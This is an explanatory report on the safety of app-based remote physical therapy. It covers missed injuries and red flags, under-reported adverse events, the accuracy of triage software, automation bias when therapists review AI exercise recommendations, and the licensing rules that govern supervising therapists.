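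## Which injuries and warning signs can a remote programme miss?

A remote programme can match a clinic's average results for pain and still fail individual patients. An exercise may injure someone or set off a flare-up. A patient may have a warning sign of a serious condition that nobody notices. Or a patient may not get better, and keep exercising for months when she needs a scan or a surgeon. Movement data help with some of these problems much more than others, and not all of them appear in a company's safety figures.

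### What the data would show in three cases

All three patients here are imaginary. A 61-year-old man with knee osteoarthritis progresses to deeper squats. He reaches the target depth every time and rates his pain at 4 out of 10. That night his knee swells, and in the morning he can barely get downstairs.

A session can look successful on the therapist's screen even if swelling develops afterwards. Sword Health's *Digital Therapist Instructions for Use* (2025), the manual for its European and British customers, tells patients to rate the pain they felt during the session. The therapist will learn of later swelling only if the patient writes to her or exercises again. If he exercises, his squats will probably be shallower. He can also flag them as troublesome or skip them, in which case the app asks him to choose one of four reasons. If he stops altogether, his therapist sees a gap in his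 sessions that could equally be a holiday. An injury during the optional warm-ups and stretches would leave no movement data, because Sword's software does not track them.

The accounts clerk with the dragging foot has a compressed nerve in her lower back. Her main exercise is the bridge, which works her hips and thighs but not the muscles that lift the foot, so the software records good repetitions. Her leg pain may also ease as the nerve stops working, so a falling pain score can mislead. Good form and falling pain would normally be reasons to make the exercises harder. If she then develops numbness between her legs and trouble passing urine, she may have cauda equina syndrome and needs emergency care. Motion sensors and cameras don't measure either symptom, so somebody has to ask her about them, or she has to realise that they matter and tell someone.

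A 54-year-old decorator has shoulder pain from a torn tendon. His pain falls from 6 to 5 in the first few weeks and stays there, and he cannot raise his arm above shoulder height. The data clearly show both problems but not their cause, which takes an examination and perhaps a scan to find.

If the decorator's pain scores stay flat, somebody has to notice and act. In Sword's caseload study, patients rated their past week's pain only once every nine sessions, or about once a month. If he gives up after 12 sessions, he counts as a dropout, and nobody records a missed referral.

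His case would not count as an adverse event either, because his shoulder got no worse. About 36% of the high-caseload patients in *Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care* did not reach the 30% fall in pain, which is roughly 8,700 people if the rate applies to everyone who started. Many of them probably had some relief and needed no referral. But the article's results section does not report how many patients therapists referred to a doctor, so readers cannot tell whether those who needed to see one did.

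### Who is screened out at enrolment

Companies lower the risk by turning some people away. Sword's studies excluded people with serious neurological signs or heart and lung problems. Its manual also rules out people with signs of an infected joint, a stroke in the past 48 hours, unstable circulation, or a fracture that must be kept still, as well as people whose dementia, language loss or psychiatric illness interferes with using the device. The therapist can also exclude a patient for any other reason she finds during her assessment.

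The caseload study also excluded people having cancer treatment. Sword screened 41,993 people for the study, and 36,186 started. The rest, about one in seven, were ineligible or did not start for other reasons.

An early version of Kaia's app left more of the screening to the user. According to *Treatment of Low Back Pain with a Digital Multidisciplinary Pain Treatment App*, users had to confirm that they had none of the red flags on a list based on German guidelines, that they had already seen a physician about their back, and that they had no medical reason to avoid physiotherapy. A user who misread a question or wanted to get started could confirm all three and begin, even if one was untrue.

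Screening is sensible, but a low rate of harm among people who passed is little evidence that a programme is safe for people who didn't, such as those with several serious illnesses. The Peterson Health Technology Institute recommended that companies work with insurers and clinicians to improve triage and gather more evidence on moderately and highly complex cases. Enrolment checks can also miss warning signs that appear later, such as a foot that begins to drag in week five.

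### What Kaia's users reported

The best-known safety figures for an exercise app come from Kaia's users in 2018 and 2019. In *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App*, Jain, Norman and colleagues (2021) searched users' messages to their coach or customer support for mentions of harm. Post-market surveillance means tracking a product's problems once it is on sale. One author worked for Kaia.

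Of 138,337 users, 125 (0.09%) reported at least one adverse event, for a total of 142 events. Of these, 83 were increased pain, 25 were muscle problems such as cramp and soreness, and 19 were unpleasant sensations such as pins and needles. The rest were mostly headaches, dizziness and poor sleep.

One user reported an operation, the only event the researchers classed as serious. The company asked for details, but the user did not supply them, so nobody on the study knew what kind of operation it was or whether it was related to the exercises. The researchers recorded it as possibly related.

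Kaia Health's press release about the study correctly said that fewer than 1% of users had reported an adverse event. But the article also cites earlier studies of live physical therapy for back pain, which found adverse events in 7% to 11% of patients, around 80 to 120 times Kaia's rate. It is hard to believe that the same kinds of exercise are a hundred times safer at home with an app.

Part of the gap arises because people used the app on only 7.3 days on average, which gave them less time to get hurt than a full course of therapy would. The reports amount to one event per 7,073 active days. At that rate, 24 days of exercise would produce 0.34 events per 100 users, still only about a twentieth of the lower figure for live therapy.

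Under-reporting, which Jain and colleagues consider likely, probably explains most of the remaining gap. Nobody prompted users to report harm. Customer support staff sorted messages first, and only those they flagged as medical went to a doctor. The study would count a user who hurt her back and deleted the app as having no adverse event.

Among users whose age was known, 26 of the 22,824 aged 55 to 64 reported an event, compared with 4 of the 25,531 aged 25 to 34. This difference is also hard to interpret, because older users may get hurt more often or may be more likely to write to a coach when they do.

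### How a busy therapist can lower the recorded rate

An injury at home enters the safety figures only if the patient notices it, connects it with the programme and tells someone, and that person recognises it as an adverse event and records it. In Sword's programme, that person is usually the therapist. Patients in the caseload study were told to report events to their therapist. Under the European manual, patients are also meant to report serious incidents through their therapist, who must notify Sword Health without delay.

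This makes the count depend on her workload. In simple terms:

recorded events = actual events × share that patients report × share that the therapist records

The numbers below are invented.

| | Therapist with enough time | Overloaded therapist, same harm | Overloaded therapist, 50% more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Reported by patients (half) | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Share of reports the therapist records | 80% | 40% | 40% |
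| Recorded events | 40 | 20 | 30 |

In the last column, harm rises by half while the recorded rate falls by a quarter. Sword recorded a slightly lower rate of treatment-related events at 129 patients per therapist, which may likewise reflect missed events rather than less harm. However, therapists in that group also contacted their patients more often, which may have revealed more problems.

Patients may also report less when they think their therapist is busy, or when they get only automated replies. Some events are found only because another clinician happens to look. In a randomised trial of Kaia's app, *App-based multidisciplinary back pain treatment versus combined physiotherapy plus online education*, the only adverse event was a slipped disc, found on a routine scan ordered by the patient's own doctor. The researchers thought the exercises were very unlikely to have caused it, because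 the patient had no new symptoms.

Jain and colleagues recommend asking users about harm frequently and following up each report for details. A service could ask every patient each week about new weakness, numbness or bladder trouble, which would also help to catch red flags. A company that did this would record more adverse events than its competitors and look less safe, so buyers should ask how each company collects its figures before comparing them.

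### What regulators have on file

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of harm from medical devices in its MAUDE database. Web searches found no reports naming Sword, Hinge Health or Kaia. The searches for Hinge Health instead returned clearance papers such as FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* for the company's Enso nerve stimulator, a separate product from the exercise programme. Reports may still exist, because these searches do not reach every record in MAUDE and did not cover the British or European databases.

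Counting adverse-event reports by device type does not help much. AccessGUDID's *Digital Therapist* (2021), an entry in a US government device register, gives Sword's product the FDA code ISD, for "Exerciser, Measuring". The same code covers therapeutic exercise bicycles, treadmills and rowing machines, according to Innolitics' *ISD · Exerciser, Measuring*. An unofficial tally of FDA data, on a page about a 1987 exercise machine, *UPPERCYCLE STATIONARY EXERCISE MACHINES*, shows a total of two adverse-event reports across all devices with this code, but does not identify the products or the period covered.

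Two reports would be very few for so many machines, probably because people rarely report such injuries. In the United States, monitoring after approval relies mostly on reports from manufacturers and health care facilities, or on trials that manufacturers run, according to *Postmarket Surveillance of Software Medical Devices*. When a patient exercises at home, usually no facility is involved, so the FDA will probably hear of her injury only if she reports it herself, or if she tells the company and the company passes it on.

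Companies could look for harm without waiting for patients to report it. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* notes that some manufacturers already submit reports drawn from registries, health records or medical claims. Hinge Health uses claims to find people who may want to enrol. Similar data could show how many members had emergency spinal surgery or a cancer diagnosis soon after starting a programme. Reviewers could check whether those members had shown warning signs earlier.

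### Can software recognise who should not exercise?

The studies that test this directly are small. In *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence*, Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke (2024) asked 20 therapists to judge 944 exercises that software had recommended to 80 patients. Both the software and the cases came from medicalmotion, a German company with which Griefahn is affiliated. The software applies if-then rules written by experts rather than learning from data, and it blocks any exercise that the patient gives the lowest possible rating.

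The therapists reached 90.5% agreement that the exercises carried no risk. The article also states that three therapists agreed on a risk in 0.08% of exercises, but that would be less than one of the 944 exercises, so the figure must measure something else or be wrong.

The therapists' concerns had some basis. Patients rated exercises on a scale from 0 (painful) to 10 (not noticeable). The loosening exercises that therapists considered risky averaged 4.65, and the others averaged 5.56. But Griefahn and colleagues defined risk as a possible increase in pain or discomfort, so they did not test whether the software would detect cancer or a compressed nerve.

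Another test in the same registered project came closer to that question by checking for contraindications, which are reasons not to give a patient exercise therapy. Again, 20 therapists judged 80 cases. They reached a consensus on 64, finding a contraindication in 29 and none in 35. The software had 100% sensitivity (the share of patients with a contraindication whom it flagged) and 100% specificity (the share of patients without one whom it did not flag).

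Those scores appear to cover only the 64 cases with a consensus. The other 16, a fifth of the total, had no agreed answer to score against, and they were the cases where a second opinion would have been most useful. The samples are also small enough that flagging 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 88%, and clearing 35 out of 35 is compatible with a true specificity as low as 90%.

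The larger problem is that researchers checked the software against therapists' opinions of a written case and did not examine the patients to find out what was wrong with them. The same problem weakens Sword's agreement checks.

Flok Health's pilot among NHS staff was closer to everyday triage, but it did not systematically follow up the patients whom the software accepted, so the software's sensitivity for red flags can't be calculated from it. To measure that sensitivity, a company would have to follow accepted patients for several months, count the serious diagnoses from any source, and work out how many the software should have caught.

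### Seven patients in 700

Even a fairly accurate flagging system produces many false alarms when few patients need help. In an invented example, a therapist has 700 patients, 7 of whom need a referral in a given month, and the system has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

- Patients correctly flagged: 7 × 0.85 = 5.95, or about 6
- Patients missed: 7 − 5.95 = 1.05, or about 1
- False alarms: 693 × 0.10 = 69.3, or about 69

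The therapist gets about 75 alerts, and only one in 13 is for a patient who needs a referral. After a few dozen false alarms, she may well start to expect the next one to be false.

If each alert takes a 20-minute call, the therapist needs 25 hours a month to handle them all. She may not have that much time, since first calls with new patients could leave her only about 48 hours a month for everything else. With 57 patients and the same system, she would get about six alerts a month and could easily make all the calls.

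Now suppose she has time for only half of the 75 alerts and takes them in no particular order. The last column shows a therapist with the same limited time using a stricter system, with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Original system, all alerts read | Original system, half read | Stricter system, same limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| Alerts the therapist reads | 75 | 38 | 38 |
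| Patients needing referral whom she finds | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Missed because the system did not flag them | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Missed because she did not read the alert | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the therapist has time to read only half the alerts, she misses four of the seven patients who need a referral instead of one. The system's sensitivity is still 85%, but the service now finds only about 43% of these patients. A company that advertises its software's accuracy without stating what share of alerts its therapists read omits a figure needed to calculate how many such patients the service finds.

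The stricter system misses more patients who need attention, but a therapist with so little time finds more of these patients when she uses it because she makes fewer unnecessary calls. A therapist who could read everything would still do better with the less strict system. The best setting therefore depends on the caseload, and a company that raises caseloads without changing the setting or adding staff to answer alerts can make its service less safe, even though the software is the same.

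Sorting the alerts by urgency would help. If four-fifths of the correctly flagged patients were in the top half of the original system's list, the therapist would find about five of the seven in the same time. But a ranking based on movement and pain scores could put the clerk near the bottom, since she does her bridges well and her pain is falling. Asking her directly about new weakness or numbness, and sending any "yes" straight to a clinician, would help her more than a better ranking of the same data.

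## Do therapists catch the AI's mistakes?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives physical therapists deliberately wrong exercise recommendations and counts how many they reject. Researchers have run similar experiments with radiologists and physicians, and even experienced ones often followed the wrong advice. Therapists probably have the same weakness, but how often they would miss a mistake in exercise data is unknown.

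When therapists review many recommendations, a lower catch rate can let through many more mistakes. Suppose a therapist has to approve 1,400 recommendations a week, roughly one for each session that 700 active patients complete, and 2% of them, or 28, are wrong. About 6 mistakes reach patients if she catches 80% of them, and about 17 if she catches 40%. Over a year, the difference comes to nearly 600 mistakes. Many would be trivial, such as an extra set of an easy exercise, but some could hurt a patient.

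### What physiotherapists do with treatment suggestions

The closest evidence is a Norwegian study, *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (Klevanger, Bones and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 10 physiotherapists who had used SupportPrim PT. This software searches past patients who recovered well for the three most similar to the current patient, and shows how their therapists treated them. Three of the study's four researchers had helped to develop the software.

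Most of the physiotherapists used the suggestions to confirm a plan they already had. They also noticed some bad suggestions, such as activity levels they considered unsuitable for some patients with chronic fatigue syndrome. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they sometimes avoided showing it to the patient.

However, these physiotherapists had good working conditions. They had examined the patient in person, first consultations usually lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and they had often settled on a treatment before they opened the suggestions. A remote therapist working through a queue of session data may have none of these advantages. Interviewees can also report only the mistakes they noticed. One physiotherapist liked the software because it gave "a clarification of what is true", but its agreement would be false reassurance if both were wrong.

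In the study by Griefahn and colleagues, therapists judged whether software had recommended risky exercises. The study tested the software and planted no mistakes for the therapists to find. A test of the therapists could be simple. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each evaluated 21 written cases and accepted or rejected the AI's advice. A company could do the same with therapists and session data.

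### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, these physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

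The course did not prevent the effect. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Sánchez also describes two experiments in breast imaging. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying mammograms and told them the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the other experiment, 10 NHS screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, including some cancers that the software had missed. The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback.

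| Reviewers | What the software got wrong | Result for comparison | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with AI training | Diagnostic advice in 3 of 6 cases | 84.9% with unaltered advice | 73.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Category of a mammogram | 79.7% correct with right advice | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Category of a mammogram | 82.3% correct with right advice | 45.5% |
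| Breast-screening readers | Missed a cancer | Found 71% unaided | Found 39% |
| All radiography participants | Reading of an image | Accuracy before the advice | 4.8 points lower |
| Radiography students | Reading of an image | Accuracy before the advice | 9.6 points lower |

Wrong AI advice should do less harm in practice than the radiologists' steep falls in accuracy suggest. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists given wrong advice with radiologists given right advice, so the gap includes the loss of helpful advice as well as the damage done by the mistake. The same is true of the trial in Pakistan. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the mammogram test were wrong, far more than in real use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

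Comparisons with unaided work are better evidence that wrong AI advice does harm. The screening readers did much worse than they had alone, though there were only 10 of them and the researchers had chosen a set of cases with many errors. The loss in radiography was smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

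The cancers that the software missed may be the most relevant case for exercise programmes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human factors research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the software did not flag. If the exercise software does not flag the clerk's dragging foot, her therapist may assume that all is well.

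People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A second therapist may therefore be a weak check on a change if they can see that a colleague has already approved it.

### Why approval fails

A recommendation gives the therapist a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. A therapist who sees "add a third set" may only look for a reason to refuse, rather than work out what the patient needs next, as they would have to do alone. They will seldom find a reason to refuse when the data are ambiguous.

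Careful checking also feels pointless when mistakes are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention. A therapist who has just checked 49 sound recommendations has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere, but the fiftieth may be wrong. In experiments where 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong, participants may become suspicious, so these experiments could underestimate how often a reviewer misses a rare mistake.

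Accepting an AI's suggestion is usually less work than rejecting it. In a portal, a therapist may be able to accept an exercise with one click, while rejecting it can mean choosing another and writing to the patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

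Evidence on time pressure is thinner. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In about 7% of assessments with AI support (38 of 560), they abandoned a correct judgement because the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change that rate. It seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate, but there was too little data to test this formally. If the same holds for therapists, time pressure might make the mistakes they accept larger rather than more frequent.

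Physicians in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes per case, while a therapist with 1,400 recommendations a week has less than two minutes for each. These times are not directly comparable, because diagnosis is harder than checking a change of exercise, but a lack of time cannot fully explain why clinicians accept bad advice.

Sword's tool gives the therapist reasons for each recommendation, but these may help less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A therapist can verify a reason such as "completed every repetition, pain 2 out of 10" within seconds, but can do little to check one such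 as "similar patients usually progress at this point".

### Does skill fade?

Sánchez found direct evidence only from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Among colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which the endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

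A relative drop of a fifth is large, but the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season may explain part of the drop. The study also does not show that the loss lasts.

Endoscopists still did some procedures without AI, so researchers could notice a decline, but a remote therapist who gets a recommendation after every session may never work without one. The cases that Sword's tool left to the therapist were probably the unusual ones, in which she most needed her own judgement. A newly qualified therapist might never develop that judgement. Sánchez proposes that health services try out regular audits of clinicians' unassisted competence, but says the idea still needs validation.

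### When clinicians do better with AI

The trials that show benefits are larger than the experiments that show harm. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). This trial is the best support for the companies' argument that software frees clinicians' attention for difficult cases.

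In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In both trials, the software pointed to something the clinician could inspect immediately, but a therapist cannot inspect in advance how a knee will react the next day to a deeper squat.

The results are less clear when the clinician has to weigh many kinds of information. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a collaborative version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first improved from 75% to 82% after seeing it. The article gives the AI's score when working alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither trial showed clinicians with AI outperforming the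 AI alone, and neither included planted errors.

Clinicians can also err by trusting good software too little. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI support. This support corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and reduced accuracy in only 32 cases. The AI itself was wrong 120 times, or 2.3%, which is close to the rate in the example above. Rare mistakes therefore do not always get past a reviewer. The counts also imply that the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong 460 times, and that the AI had been right in at least 340 of those cases. The pathologists in this trial made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A therapist who rejects too many sound progressions would likewise slow her patients' recovery.

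A rise in average accuracy can hide the harm from the AI's mistakes. In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. With those effects, average accuracy would still rise as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). But its mistakes could still harm individual patients, especially one with a compressed nerve.

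Clinicians also correct many mistakes when they edit AI drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, found that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editors expect to find mistakes when errors are that common. Omissions are harder to spot because the editor has to notice what is missing. A rarer error appeared in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, where one of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, but the least experienced left it in.

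Experiments may exaggerate automation bias when participants have little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had experts doing tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine used unfamiliar tasks or paid online workers, who tend to rush. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians had copied AI assessments into their notes. Therapists reviewing their own patients may therefore catch more of the AI's mistakes than participants in experiments do, provided they have time to look.

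### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

An acceptance rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that therapists approve, and an override rate is the share they reject or change. If a company reported a 99% acceptance rate, the software could be excellent, or the therapists could be approving recommendations without checking them.

The table returns to the therapist with 1,400 recommendations a week. It assumes that she never rejects a sound one.

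| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of mistakes she catches | Rejected per week | Acceptance rate | Mistakes that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 22.4 | 98.4% | 5.6 |
| 2% | 40% | 11.2 | 99.2% | 16.8 |
| 1% | 80% | 11.2 | 99.2% | 2.8 |

Acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully a therapist reviews the AI's recommendations. A careless reviewer of the weaker tool and a careful reviewer of the better one both accept 99.2% of recommendations, but six times as many mistakes reach the careless reviewer's patients. A careless therapist can also have a low acceptance rate. One who rejected 22 recommendations a week at random would catch, on average, less than one mistake every two weeks.

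The low rate at which clinicians use AI-drafted replies to patients is hard to interpret. Ravindranath (2024), writing for the health news site STAT, reported that staff at nine clinics used such drafts about 12% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used in real-world pilots. But the drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so clinicians may have edited some of them for length rather than to correct mistakes. It is also hard to interpret a doctor's decision to override a drug interaction warning, because the doctor may be careless or may know that the combination is safe for this patient.

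### Remedies

Therapists could make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to do this reduces over-reliance, but it does not remove it. Wrong feedback still led some of the radiography participants to change an answer they had already given. Deciding first can also lead to worse decisions when the software is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

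In that trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and its analysis, which was meant to be independent, also seemed to follow their answers. If a therapist's decision is to serve as a check, the software should make its recommendation without seeing that decision.

A therapist could choose "easier", "same" or "harder" before the portal shows her the recommendation. Doing this for a random tenth of her 1,400 weekly sessions, at 30 seconds each, would add 70 minutes to her week. It would also keep her in practice and show the company what she decides without help.

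Better direct evidence supports warnings about the reliability of individual recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, three with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on scores from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

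The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. The ratings would also fail if all the models lacked the same information, such as the fact that the clerk drags a foot.

For exercise programmes, the case for the other remedies so far seems to rest on arithmetic rather than trials. A random audit has to be large to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. If a therapist catches 80% of mistakes, about 4 in every 1,000 changes she approves will be wrong, compared with about 12 if she catches 40%. An audit of 50 changes would usually find one mistake or none either way. An audit of 1,000 could probably show the difference but, at five minutes per change, would take 83 hours.

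Planting errors is a much cheaper way to measure how well therapists catch mistakes. The company adds recommendations it knows are wrong and makes sure none reaches a patient, even if the therapist approves it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of weapons. Out of 20 planted errors, a therapist who catches 80% would find 16 on average, and one who catches 40% would find 8. With a pass mark of 13, the first would pass and the second would fail, each about 97% of the time. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because therapists would easily catch absurd ones and the test would overstate how well they catch real mistakes.

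Limiting reviews per hour would give therapists time to check each recommendation, but it would not ensure that they do. At 12 reviews an hour, 1,400 recommendations would take 117 hours, or a full week's work for about three therapists. A company with this limit would have to hire more therapists, lower its caseloads or let the software make some changes without approval.

Sánchez proposes that health services evaluate override rates as a safety indicator. Companies could publish the rates alongside the share of planted errors that therapists catch, which would make the rates much easier to interpret. They could also break the rates down by type of decision. A therapist who accepts 99% of all recommendations may be doing her job well, but if she accepts 99% of proposals to increase the load after a patient's pain has risen, somebody should look at how she reviews them.

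## What do licensing, device and payment rules require of the supervising therapist?

American licensing rules hold the physical therapist responsible for a patient's care, however much of it software delivers. But states limit how many assistants and aides a therapist may supervise, not how many patients. The therapist's duties in California and Texas are too general to settle whether a therapist must approve each change that software proposes. Device law applies mainly to the company that makes the software. Medicare requires a minimum amount of therapist time, but only as a condition of payment, and employers buy these programmes under their own contracts.

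### Who may evaluate a patient and change the plan

Every state licenses physical therapists under its own practice act, and a state board writes the detailed rules. The Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners' *Section 322.2* lists the therapist's duties, including examining and evaluating the patient at the start, writing the plan of care, and carrying it out or directing others who do. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2622* makes the therapist responsible for "managing all aspects of the care of each patient".

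Sword's 2022–23 recommendation tool fits this model fairly easily, because a therapist spoke to the patient first and then accepted or rejected each change. Hinge Health's process, in which an algorithm drafts the exercises, is harder to classify. A therapist who evaluates the patient and adopts the draft as her own plan has probably done what Texas requires. But if she sees only the patients who ask for a video call, it is much less clear who wrote the plan for the others.

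When several therapists share a patient in California, the one who performs the first evaluation is the "therapist of record" and is in charge until another therapist takes over that role. The Physical Therapy Board of California's *Section 1398.44* sets this rule and requires a written system for the transfer. Some of Sword's women's health therapists hold the first consultation and then pass the patient on. In California, these therapists would remain responsible until the reassignment took effect.

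The therapist also needs permission to practise where the patient is. The Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners allows a therapist to treat a patient in Texas from anywhere if the therapist has a Texas licence or a "compact privilege", which lets therapists licensed in one participating state practise in another. For patients outside Texas, the rules of the other state or country apply. A national company therefore cannot give a new patient to whichever therapist is free, and a shortage of licensed therapists in one state can raise caseloads there. Some states also require a medical referral. According to Sword Health's *Terms and Conditions* for American patients, an outside physician group may provide one during enrolment.

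Texas also restricts purely asynchronous care. The Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners' *Section 322.5* requires live audio or video interaction when a therapist treats someone remotely, so a programme that relies entirely on messages does not meet the rule. A programme that opens with a video call meets it at least once, but how the rule applies is less clear if the therapist calls in the first week and then approves changes from session data for the next 11 weeks.

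The Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners' October 2025 amendment to that rule (*§322.5 Telehealth*, 2025) concerns the patient's informed consent and leaves the live-interaction requirement unchanged. Sword Health's *Consent to Telehealth Services* warns patients that the professional cannot examine them in person and may therefore be limited in assessing their condition.

A therapist must also recognise when exercise is the wrong treatment. Rules filed by the State of Oregon (2025) require therapists to refer a patient immediately if signs or symptoms call for another provider's diagnosis or treatment. The duty applies whenever such symptoms are present, even if software hasn't flagged them. But a therapist can hardly refer the clerk for a dragging foot without knowing about it, and the duty doesn't include a schedule for asking patients about symptoms.

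### Limits on assistants, but not on patients

The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) publishes the limits on how many people a therapist may supervise in each of 53 jurisdictions: the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In 38 of them the limit is between two and five people. Another 13 have no limit, and two leave it to professional judgement. Depending on the jurisdiction, the limits cover assistants, aides, students or people with temporary licences.

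California limits a therapist to two assistants at a time and one aide, but this limit does not stop her from supervising software that guides 700 patients. Texas has no fixed number. The Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners' *Section 322.3* makes each therapist responsible for deciding how many assistants and aides she can supervise safely.

The Physical Therapy Board of California lets assistants treat patients while the supervising therapist is somewhere else. Indiana, however, limits a therapist to three full-time assistants when the therapist and assistant do not hold their daily consultation face to face.

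A board could try to apply the rules for assistants to software by analogy, and they would be demanding. California therapists must ensure that an assistant does not function autonomously, and the assistant must report any change in the patient's condition that falls outside the planned progress. Prior approval would probably meet both requirements, but review by exception might not. With a three-point threshold for flags, the clerk's therapist is never told about her two-point rise in pain, which a human assistant might well have had to report. Texas also requires a therapist who supervises assistants to be on call and readily available during treatment, which would be difficult when patients exercise at midnight.

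When software decides that a patient is ready for more, it takes over part of a job that licensing rules give to the therapist. This distinguishes it from ordinary exercise equipment, which therapists have always used without counting it. However, Oregon's rule against improper delegation supports treating software as equipment, because it concerns tasks given to "another person".

The closest these rules come to a caseload limit is California's "continuing responsibility to follow the progress of each patient". A full-time therapist with 700 active patients has at most 3.4 minutes a week for each. A board would have to judge whether that is enough, and would probably do so only after a complaint about one patient. Sword Health's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) for British public bodies disclaim any control over a licensed specialist's clinical judgement. But a company that sets caseloads affects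 how much time a therapist has to exercise that judgement for each patient, even if it never interferes with her decisions.

### What the professional bodies say

State boards regulate the licensee, not the AI system, as FSBPT's president, David Relling, explains in *Artificial Intelligence Use at FSBPT*. The federation's Model Practice Act, a template for state laws, makes the therapist "fully responsible" for managing a patient's physical therapy, and Relling reads this as applying with or without AI. FSBPT's *Next Gen Credentialing*, an article mainly about examinations, also says that an AI system is not responsible for a harmful recommendation it makes.

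Relling also argues that clinicians need to know the data and algorithm behind a tool to make good decisions, and that companies often keep these details secret. A therapist can therefore be fully responsible for recommendations from software she cannot inspect.

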